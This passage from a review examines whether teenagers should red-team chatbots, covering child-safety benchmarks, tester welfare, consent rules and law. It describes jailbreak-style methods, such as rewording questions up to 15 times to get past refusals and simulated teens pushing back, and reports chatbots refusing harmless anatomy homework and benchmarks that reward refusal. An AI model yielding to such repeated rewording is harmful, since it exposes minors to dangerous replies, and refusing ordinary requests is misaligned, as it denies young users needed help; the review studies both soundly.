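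The practitioners agreed less about particular answers. One thought that telling a child to talk to their mother could be very dangerous in the circumstances described, while another endorsed the advice. Some were reluctant to criticise a chatbot for giving information that a child could find with a search engine. Cha and colleagues report no measure of agreement, and their design could hardly have produced a reliable one, because 19 people each saw only two or three of the 12 scenarios, an average of three to five people per scenario.

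Several of the most useful comments were predictions about young people. One practitioner expected that a child who didn't realise a relationship was abusive would never ring a number labelled a sexual assault line. The same person thought that telling children that school staff must report abuse would frighten them out of asking for help. These predictions are plausible, but only young people can confirm them. A researcher could test them by showing teenagers two versions of an answer, without asking anyone to attack a chatbot.

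Practitioners also know about children whom a workshop would never reach. A social worker, for example, may have met many whose parents would not sign a consent form. Cha and colleagues point out that parental consent rules tend to exclude the young people at highest risk, and that children may withhold sensitive facts when nobody can promise confidentiality.

### Simulated children

Language models can play a child in thousands of conversations, but researchers have to show that the simulated child resembles a real one.

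In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate a "curious child" rather than a hostile adult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote opening questions on seven subjects, including physical harm, pornography and fraud. A program reworded each question until ChatGPT gave an unsuitable answer or 15 attempts had failed. Adults then typed the questions into ChatGPT from a child's account and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts. None arrived for fraud, hate speech, malware or invasions of privacy, and only occasional ones arrived for the other three subjects. ChatGPT also refused some harmless requests, such as help with anatomy homework.

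These results are useful evidence about the alerts, whoever typed the questions, but much weaker evidence about curious children. Rewording a question 15 times to get round a refusal is what a determined attacker does. The paper's sample question, about how someone might spread their perspective widely, doesn't sound like a child's either. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their opening questions with child development specialists or against real children's speech.

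Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions for KIDBench, a chatbot test focused on children aged 7 to 11. They based the questions on online posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children had asked or experienced. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology considered the scenarios representative. Telling the chatbots that the user was a child aged 7 to 11 raised their scores by 1.67 points on a five-point scale.

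But adults can only post about questions they have heard. KIDBench probably lacks the questions that a ten-year-old would ask a chatbot because no adult is listening. Children whom a parent or relative might be harming have the most reason to hide their questions from the adults at home. In one of KIDBench's more worrying results, about a quarter of 65 answers to such children recommended turning to a parent or family member without checking that the person was safe.

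The main objection to MinorBench, a hand-built set of 299 prompts that Khoo, Chua and Shong published in 2025, is that it scores refusal as the safe response. Cha and colleagues point out that it flags a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party, which might be out of place in a classroom but is reasonable for a young person to ask. A chatbot could therefore improve its score by becoming less useful to a teenager whose friend has just passed out. Taking every prompt from a real child would not solve this problem, because the scoring would still favor refusal.

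In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) put more effort into realism. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager in conversations with 18 chatbots, each up to 20 exchanges long. At certain points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply, so the teenager accepted a refusal in one and pushed back in another.

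Across 32,555 conversations, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks without special instructions, and 24.9% with instructions that gave the user's age and asked for extra care. Those instructions cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Without the instructions, failures on diagnosis, medication and drugs rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the user pushed back.

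Real teenagers could not have provided this last comparison, because nobody can have the same conversation twice and no responsible researcher would ask a distressed teenager to turn down help as an experiment. Simulation is better for this purpose, provided the simulated replies are believable.

To check whether the simulated teenagers were realistic, four clinicians compared two candidate models in a blind test. They rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. However, clinicians usually hear teenagers talk to an adult professional, and the same teenagers may write differently to a chatbot. Mock and colleagues also connected directly to the chatbots' underlying models, which, as Torney warns, leaves out age checks, parental controls and other parts of the product that a teenager would encounter.

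### Records of real conversations

Researchers who study existing conversations don't have to wonder whether the wording is realistic. In *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 344 chat logs, 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, and 153 reported incidents. They identified 84 risks, from bad sexual advice to the loss of social skills, without asking anyone to elicit harm.

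Their sources have different gaps. Reddit users write only about what they are willing to discuss in public, and parents wrote some of the posts. Incident databases contain only cases that somebody noticed and reported. One theme, in which the AI exploited young users' developmental vulnerability, appeared only in the chat logs, so a study of public sources alone would have missed it.

All 344 logs came from only 11 people. Yu and colleagues recruited people aged 13 to 25, so some of the 11 may have been adults. If one teenager in ten has experienced a particular harm, the chance that none of 11 randomly chosen teenagers has experienced it is 0.9^11, or about 31%. These 11 were also not a random sample. They had all agreed to share their conversations, which people with embarrassing chats had a reason to refuse, and any minors among them needed a parent's permission.

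AI companies hold far larger collections of conversations. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. A similar count of harmful answers would show how often teenagers encounter the failures that adult testers find. Even complete records would cover only what users have already asked, whereas testers can look for dangers before any child encounters them.

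### What adults miss in young people's slang

The closest thing to a direct test of adults' blind spots is *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025), which collected 100 expressions used online by Generation Alpha, people born between 2010 and 2024. Mehta, who led the work, belongs to that generation and was at a middle school in California. The study tested whether 18 parents, 12 professional moderators, 24 young people aged 11 to 14 and four language models could explain each expression, describe how its meaning changes with the setting, and recognise when it might signal harm. "Let him cook", for example, can be sincere praise for a skilled gamer or mockery of a bad one.

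| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude, the best of the four models | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3, the worst of the four models | 58% | 42% | 33% |

Adults could explain most of the expressions but recognised only about a third of the possible harms, so an adult reading a transcript could understand every word and still miss an insult. The moderators had experience on platforms for young people but scored only three points higher than parents on recognising harm, so professional experience may not be enough to close the gap.

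The young people had some advantages in this test. Mehta and Giunchiglia used focus groups of 24 people aged 11 to 14 to establish how the expressions worked, and marked answers against interpretations that young people had validated. If the same 24 took the test, they had helped to decide the correct answers. This is reasonable for meaning, because slang means whatever its speakers use it to mean, but less so for harm, where an adult might have good grounds to disagree. The young people also explained the expressions in their own words with the help of screenshots, while the parents and moderators filled in an online questionnaire.

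The paper also reports that 76% of the young participants were reluctant to discuss worrying online experiences with their parents, but no whole number out of 24 rounds to 76%.

The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, particularly for harm. The 54-point difference between young people and parents on meaning in context is better evidence, since young users are the right authority on usage. The models' scores are out of date because GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old systems. Newer models may know these expressions, but slang changes. Parents scored only 31% on expressions less than three months old, so even a word list that teenagers had approved would soon need replacing.

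Mehta and Giunchiglia studied messages between young people and did not test whether slang makes a chatbot more likely to give a harmful answer. Interviews with seven children and 13 parents, described in *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), suggest that adults miss more than vocabulary, since the parents underestimated the risks their children faced from generative AI.

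### Which harms need young testers

Research on young people and AI often relies on adults. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of AI systems that affect people under 18. Young people did not necessarily take part in these studies, because the review also accepted accounts from parents, teachers and other adults, and analyses of systems or data. Saha and colleagues cite an earlier review by Oguine and colleagues, which found that researchers often define safety by adults' views and technical signals instead of young people's experience. Saha and colleagues also found that researchers had proposed remedies for most risks but tested few of them, and that the tests often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm.

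Adults seem to be adequate substitutes for minors in testing for some harms. If an adult gets a chatbot to write a dangerous diet plan for a 13-year-old, having a real 13-year-old obtain the same plan would add nothing. The same applies to direct requests for dangerous information, sexual role-play, explicit statements about suicide, and mechanical faults such as an alert that never arrives. Adults can recognise these failures, and the exact wording of the prompts matters relatively little. The ethical rule that researchers should involve minors only when necessary is a strong reason to leave such tests to adults.

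When adults find nothing wrong, the result is less conclusive, because a teenager might have asked differently or objected to an answer the adults accepted. This uncertainty is greatest for coded insults, new slang and humiliation among classmates. It is also considerable for emotional dependence that develops over months, which a simulation of 20 exchanges can't reproduce, and for age detection, which depends on how the user behaves. Adult-run tests may work in these areas, but nobody has compared them with young people's own tests.

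Young people can help with many of these problems without eliciting harmful output. Participants in the slang study explained expressions and pointed out dangers. Teenagers could also correct prompts that adults have written, or judge whether a simulated teenager is convincing. The remaining reason to ask minors to probe chatbots themselves is that they may find faults adults would not think to ask about. The teenagers in Solyst's auditing workshop found faults through their own hobbies and slang, but no adults tried the same task, so it is unknown how many of those faults adults would have missed.

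## Welfare, consent and law when minors probe harmful outputs

Even if teenagers find faults that adults miss, an organiser has to work out whether the search could hurt them, who can consent to their taking part, and what the law forbids. No trial seems to have measured how eliciting harmful replies from a chatbot affects minors. The nearest evidence concerns adults who test AI systems and teenagers who answer researchers' questions about suicide, and the research on adults is more worrying.

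### Harm to adult testers

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries its own mental health risks because testers help to create the material that upsets them. Unlike a content moderator, who reviews what somebody else has posted, a red-teamer has to imagine a malicious user, write what that person would write, keep prompting until the system produces something harmful, record it and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this interactional labour.

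In a study by Zhang and colleagues, red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, guilt and hypervigilance (being constantly on guard). These testers felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. If teenagers react the same way, a workshop that awards points for harmful replies could be hardest on the participants who do best.

Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person may not fully protect testers from stress. In Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, participants thought they were giving electric shocks to someone who had answered questions wrongly. Slater and colleagues repeated it with a computer-generated woman, and participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. Those who communicated with her only by text, as people do with a chatbot, were also stressed, though less than those who could see and hear her. The experiment measured stress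 during the task, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

Other parallels are looser. American veterans who killed people in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers adjust for how much violence each group saw. This supports the idea that taking part is worse than watching, but killing a person is very different from typing a message. Spence and colleagues surveyed 188 content moderators and found moderate to severe lasting distress in 93.1% of them. But moderators may look at thousands of images or videos a day, and the most distressed may have been the most willing to answer.

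This evidence makes harm plausible but does not show how common it is. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the people who tested Anthropic's models in 2022 mostly felt positive about the work. But distress rose sharply among Kim's South Korean participants after 45 minutes of attacking chatbots about a prejudice they had suffered. Even a short session can evidently distress people when the subject is personal, as self-harm would be for some teenagers.

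Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposed safeguards from other professions. Actors "de-role" after playing a disturbing character, using routines to separate themselves from the character, and red-teamers could keep a separate computer profile for attacks for the same purpose. Journalists who handle violent footage treat exposure like a dose of radiation, watching for warning signs and cutting back when they appear. Managers could vary red-teamers' assignments, as some do for social workers. These suggestions are sensible and mostly cheap, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers.

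They suggest presenting red-teaming as bearing witness on behalf of people whom AI might harm. This framing needs care with minors. It may make the work more meaningful to an adult employee, but a 15-year-old who hears that other children's safety depends on her may find it harder to stop.

Access to support also depends on who employs the tester. OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support organisers are willing to provide.

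### Asking teenagers about suicide

Ethics committees often fear that talking about suicide will give someone the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* describes a 2015 survey in which 65% of committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

Gould and colleagues tested this fear in 2005 with a randomised trial of a suicide screening programme in schools. According to *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*, students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards than students who did not. Among students at high risk because of depression, substance use or an earlier suicide attempt, those who answered the questions reported less distress (p = 0.01) and less suicidal behaviour (p = 0.02) than those who did not.

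*Adolescents' reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* reports that Robinson and colleagues also screened whole classrooms and found no link between the questions and distress. It also mentions a study of people who had recently suffered physical or sexual abuse, in which 6% regretted taking part in research and 45% found it beneficial. A small minority of participants may therefore need support even when most are fine.

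*The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews, is more cautious about screening. It covers two studies with 2,650 participants aged 13 to 19. Neither found serious adverse effects, but the overview rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because the studies recorded few incidents and did not report the numbers. The trials are good grounds for letting teenagers discuss self-harm with a researcher, though they can't rule out rare harm.

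The reasons for allowing surveys that ask teenagers about suicidal thoughts apply much less to letting them elicit harmful replies from a chatbot. A committee can read every survey question before approving it, but it can't read the chatbot's replies in advance. A question about suicidal thoughts contains no advice, whereas a faulty chatbot might agree that life is hopeless or explain how to hide an injury. Because the reply responds to teenagers' own words, it may also feel personal, and they may blame themselves for producing it.

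A student who has answered a question moves on to the next one, while a tester who has found a weakness has a reason to keep pressing on it. Being asked by an adult may also relieve a student who has been hiding something, which might explain why distress fell among Gould's high-risk students. A tester gets no comparable relief from a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

The nearest evidence on harmful content itself is a study in which researchers used images or words about self-injury. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that these did not appreciably change participants' desire to die. This is mildly reassuring, but seeing such material is different from reading a message that tells the reader to injure herself.

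*Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* suggests that a brief dip in mood can be acceptable if researchers can restore the participant's mood and the benefits outweigh the risks. It adds that ethics committees may worry more about anonymous or online studies, where researchers have no direct contact with participants.

### The US rules, step by step

The main US federal rules on research with children come from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and appear in Title 45, Part 46, Subpart D of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover only research that HHS conducts or supports, so they do not apply to a company that runs a red-teaming event with its own money. They are still a useful guide, because following them makes an organiser take the decisions in a sensible order.

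The organiser first establishes whether the participants are children. Under the rules, a child is anyone too young to consent legally to the study's procedures, and that age depends on local law. In most states, a 17-year-old red-teamer would count as a child.

An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that must approve the study, then judges the risk. Risk is "minimal" if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. This judgement determines which of four sections applies.

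| Section | Level of risk | Main extra conditions | Parents who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | Minimal | None | One may be enough |
| 405 | More than minimal, with a possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives | One may be enough |
| 406 | Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The study resembles the child's normal experiences and should yield vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Usually both |
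| 407 | Research that doesn't fit the other sections | The study addresses a serious problem for children, and the HHS Secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Usually both |

In practice, section 404 is the only category likely to suit a red-teaming workshop. Learning to distrust a chatbot might count as a direct benefit under section 405, but the workshop would probably fail that section's comparison with alternatives, because an organiser could teach the same lesson without asking anybody to elicit harmful outputs. Section 406 requires knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition, which a study of chatbots would not produce. Section 407 would require an application to a member of the cabinet, which few organisers of a two-hour workshop will want to make.

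Much therefore depends on what counts as daily life. An organiser could argue that teenagers already ask chatbots about self-harm at home, so doing it under supervision adds no risk. This argument is reasonable for a few ordinary questions, but weaker for an hour of deliberate attempts to get the worst possible answer, which few teenagers make in daily life. The organiser can also lower the risk, and HHS accepts in its guidance that measures to prevent harm may affect whether a study counts as minimal risk.

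The organiser then obtains parental permission and the child's assent. Assent has to be active, so a teenager who merely complies has not given it. Adolescents who understand about as much as adults should receive similar information to adults. If a committee has required assent and the child refuses, the refusal stands even if the parents have agreed.

Committees can waive assent when children are too young or unwell to consult, which would not apply to most teenagers. They can waive parental permission when it is not a reasonable way to protect the participants, as with neglected or abused children, provided that other laws allow it and there is another safeguard. HHS suggests a child advocate or someone who monitors assent. A study of how chatbots advise gay teenagers who haven't told their parents might also qualify for this waiver, because the permission form could reveal their sexuality.

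### Who is missing when parents must agree

Researchers distinguish active consent, where a child can take part only if a parent agrees, from passive consent, where the child takes part unless a parent objects. HHS rules define parental permission as agreement, which fits active consent, so an organiser would normally need a waiver to use passive consent under them.

*The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors* (Liu, Cox and colleagues, 2017) combined studies going back to 1975 to see whether active consent biases research. It included unpublished dissertations, which makes the result less dependent on what journals chose to publish. In the 13 school-based studies, response rates were significantly higher with passive consent.

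Requiring permission seems to make a sample less representative as well as smaller. IHPI (2017), a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, reported that surveys on risky or illegal behaviour may include too few older adolescents, boys and Black teenagers when participants need permission.

Researchers usually know little about teenagers whose parents never return the consent form. *Differential Attrition Rates and Active Parental Consent* describes a study that first collected data at several sites with passive consent, then had to switch to active consent in later years. The researchers could therefore compare the early answers of students whose parents later gave active consent with those of students whose parents refused or didn't reply. Active consent reduced participation and left at-risk students under-represented.

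Requiring parental consent could leave a red team with too few teenagers who have relevant experience. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 teenagers have asked a chatbot about self-harm, and that parents agree for only eight of them but for 64 of the other 80. That leaves 72 volunteers, and the share who have asked about self-harm falls from 20% to 11%. If the organiser picks 12 participants at random, the chance that none of them has asked about it rises from about 7% (0.8^12) to about 24% (0.889^12).

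The workshop would also underestimate how many teenagers ask such questions, and might miss the wordings and situations that only these teenagers know. Recruiting more people in the same way would reduce the chance of missing these teenagers altogether, but it would not reduce the bias in the estimate. Screening out vulnerable volunteers, as Kim's team did for good reasons, would increase that bias.

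These studies are about surveys, and parents might react differently to a request for their child to attack a chatbot. Some might be more willing because the workshop sounds educational. Parents who suspect their child would talk about problems at home have the same reasons to refuse a workshop as a survey.

Reshma Jagsi, an ethics researcher who spoke to IHPI, asked whether requiring parental consent always protects adolescents or sometimes keeps them from contributing. In a red-teaming workshop it can do both, because the teenagers it excludes may be the ones who know most about a chatbot's dangerous answers and would also be hurt most by them.

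### The right to be heard and the right to protection

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express those views on matters that affect them, and to have their views given weight according to their age and maturity. Nearly every country has ratified the Convention. The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

*Coproduction Without Youth* (Blease, Tibbs and colleagues, 2026) applies this right to research on digital mental health tools, including chatbots. It notes that young people are among the heaviest users of these tools but have little say in them. Researchers may ask young people for early ideas or have them try out an interface, then exclude them from deciding what problem to solve and whether the result works. Blease and colleagues partly blame consent requirements and ethics reviews, and want ethics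 procedures to be proportionate to the actual risk. The paper argues from existing literature and is not about red-teaming, but testing a chatbot for harm is the kind of evaluation from which it says young people are missing.

Laura Lundy's model divides participation into four parts: space to form a view, a voice to express it, an audience that listens, and influence over what happens. If teenagers report fifty faults at an event and never hear from the developer again, they have had space and a voice, but perhaps no audience or influence.

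The case for involving minors is strongest when adults are deciding what counts as harm to minors, such as whether a chatbot's flat refusal is safe. A chatbot can also reach millions of young users before researchers have finished studying it, so young people left out of testing may still find its faults while alone at home.

The Convention also supports the case for protection. Article 17 encourages governments to develop guidelines to protect children from harmful material, and Article 32 recognises their right to protection from economic exploitation and harmful work. A company that sells a chatbot to teenagers profits from it and can afford to hire adult testers. If it relies on school workshops instead, it gets the findings while children do safety work for free and bear the distress.

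Teenagers can't easily judge the risk of taking part beforehand, because even the organiser doesn't know what the chatbot will write. Paying participants addresses the complaint about free labour but doesn't reduce the risk, and generous pay might lead a teenager to ignore her doubts.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Article 12 is a right to be heard and does not mention attacking software. Letting teenagers choose which problems to test for and advise on whether a product is ready would give them more influence than many red-teaming events do, without exposing them to harmful replies.

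The main disagreement is over how many faults can be found only by teenagers talking to the chatbot directly. Keeping minors out of live testing leaves other minors at risk if there are many such faults, but including them exposes them to harm for little gain if there are few. Nobody knows how many there are, so an organiser who wants minors to attack a chatbot should have to explain why adults, or teenagers who don't see the raw replies, could not do the job.

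### Legal limits

**Age limits.** Many chatbots have a minimum age, and some are only for adults. A teenager who logs in through an adult's account may break the provider's terms. She will also be testing the wrong product, because protections for teenagers may be switched off. The simplest solution is for the developer to supply test accounts for teenagers and permit the testing in writing.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child it knows to be under 13. Under European Union law, a child can consent to an online service's use of personal data from the age of 16, and countries may lower this to 13, as the United Kingdom did. These ages apply to the service's use of data and don't determine whether a child can agree to take part in research. Messages about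 a participant's own self-harm would count as health data, which European and British law protects more strictly.

**Sexual material involving minors.** According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is already illegal in the UK, even when the images are AI-generated. A tester who gets an image generator to produce one may therefore have committed a crime, even with good intentions. Teenagers are not exempt, because the age of criminal responsibility in England is 10.

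Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies could not check whether their safeguards worked, because the law blocked such tests or made them legally risky. He also told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for creating illegal images (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

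Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. Since 29 June 2026, it has allowed the government to make regulations that give a legal defence to testers whom a minister has authorised. The defence can cover child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The regulations can also set conditions and fees for authorisation, and make it a crime to break the conditions.

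The section only gives the minister a power, and Parliament has to approve the regulations. Until they exist and the minister has authorised a particular tester, the ordinary offences apply in full. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the government has technology companies and child safety charities in mind as testers. A minister is very unlikely to authorise a group of 15-year-olds.

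American testers have had less legal protection. Arkansas and some other states allow adversarial testing in their laws on possessing child sexual abuse material, but this does not protect testers from stricter federal laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher, told the publication that red teams were working "with one hand tied behind their backs". She wanted Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would let companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution.

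A workshop with minors is safest if it excludes sexual content altogether, in text as well as images. Organisers also need a plan in case a system produces it unprompted. Red-teamers normally save harmful outputs as evidence, but saving this kind could itself be an offence. Participants should stop and call an adult without copying or forwarding anything, and the adult should report it to the relevant hotline, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK.

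### A workshop on self-harm advice

Suppose a US university team with HHS funding wants twelve 15-year-olds to test how chatbots respond to someone who may be self-harming. Some of the safeguards the team needs follow from law or evidence, but many are a matter of judgement.

The team should first narrow what the teenagers are asked to test. Adult testers can check whether the system gives dangerous instructions, while the teenagers look for answers that miss hints of self-harm, give bad advice about whom to tell, or sound kind to an adult but would put a teenager off seeking help.

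A study can also keep teenagers from seeing unscreened replies by holding two meetings a week apart. At the first, each teenager works alone, writing opening messages as an invented character. During the week, adults send these to the chatbots and remove any reply that describes a method of self-harm or encourages it. At the second meeting, the teenagers judge the remaining replies and write what the character would type next. The adults send those messages afterwards and continue the conversations.

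This is slower than live testing, and the teenagers lose the chance to follow a sudden idea. It also relies on adults to recognise dangerous replies, and they may miss one if the danger lies in slang. But the teenagers still word the attacks and judge the answers, which are the main reasons for involving them.

| Matter | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing self-harm | Allowed | Trials of questions about suicide |
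| Excluded topics | Sexual content, injury methods, ways of hiding injuries, eating disorders | Law for sexual content, judgement for the rest |
| Reading replies | Only replies that adults have checked, for up to 30 minutes with a break | Parallels with moderators and journalists; nobody has tested the limit |
| Agreement | One parent's permission and the teenager's own assent | US regulations |
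| Supervision | In person, with one adult to four teenagers and a clinician present | Practice in earlier workshops; the ratio is judgement |
| Stopping | At any time, without a reason and with full pay | Practice in Kim's study |
| Pay | By the hour, with no bonus for harmful replies | Evidence that piece rates encourage repetition; none on minors' welfare |
| Follow-up | After one day, one week and one month | The distress in Kim's study; the timing is judgement |

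A clinician should screen each volunteer in private before the red-teaming begins. Anyone who is suicidal or has recently self-harmed should not read chatbot replies, even checked ones, because nobody has shown that this is safe. The team could still learn from these teenagers by offering them a private interview about their experience of chatbots. An interview is much closer than reading replies to the questions that did no detectable harm in Gould's trial.

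**Permission and assent.** With checked replies and a time limit, the team has a good case that the risk is minimal, so one parent's permission should be enough. The form should tell parents that the subject is self-harm. Each teenager should decide whether to take part away from her parents and friends, and decide again at the start of the second meeting, when she knows what the work is like. The team should record how many parents refused or never replied, so that readers can see how selective the group was.

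**Stopping rules.** The clinician should take a participant out of the session if she becomes withdrawn or tearful, starts writing about herself instead of the character, or rates her distress at least three points higher on a ten-point scale than when she arrived. If this happens to two of the twelve, or if a reply that describes a method gets past the adults, the session should end for everybody. No study supports these exact thresholds, but writing them down in advance means nobody has to decide under pressure whether a reaction is serious enough.

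**Disclosure of danger.** Invented characters protect privacy, but they also make it easy for a teenager to describe her own situation as fiction. The clinician should read every message on the day it is written and ask the writer privately about any that cause concern. The trials of asking people about suicide give some reassurance that a direct question will do no harm. Before the workshop starts, the team should tell participants that it will keep what they write confidential unless someone seems to be in serious danger, and whom it would tell in that case. This would usually be a parent, but it should be child protection services if the parent may be the danger. So that a writer can be identified when necessary, one person outside the research team should hold the list that links names to messages.

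There is a good argument for paying teenagers the adult rate for the same work, because a lower rate would give companies a financial reason to prefer children. The money should go to the teenager, so that parents gain nothing by pressing a reluctant child to attend. The team should also check local rules on employing minors. A developer that will use the results commercially should cover the cost.

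The clinician should contact every participant afterwards, not only those who ask for help. The team should also tell the teenagers what the developer did with their findings or, if it did nothing, why. This requires a written agreement with the developer before recruitment begins, because the team has little means of making the developer reply once it has handed over the findings.
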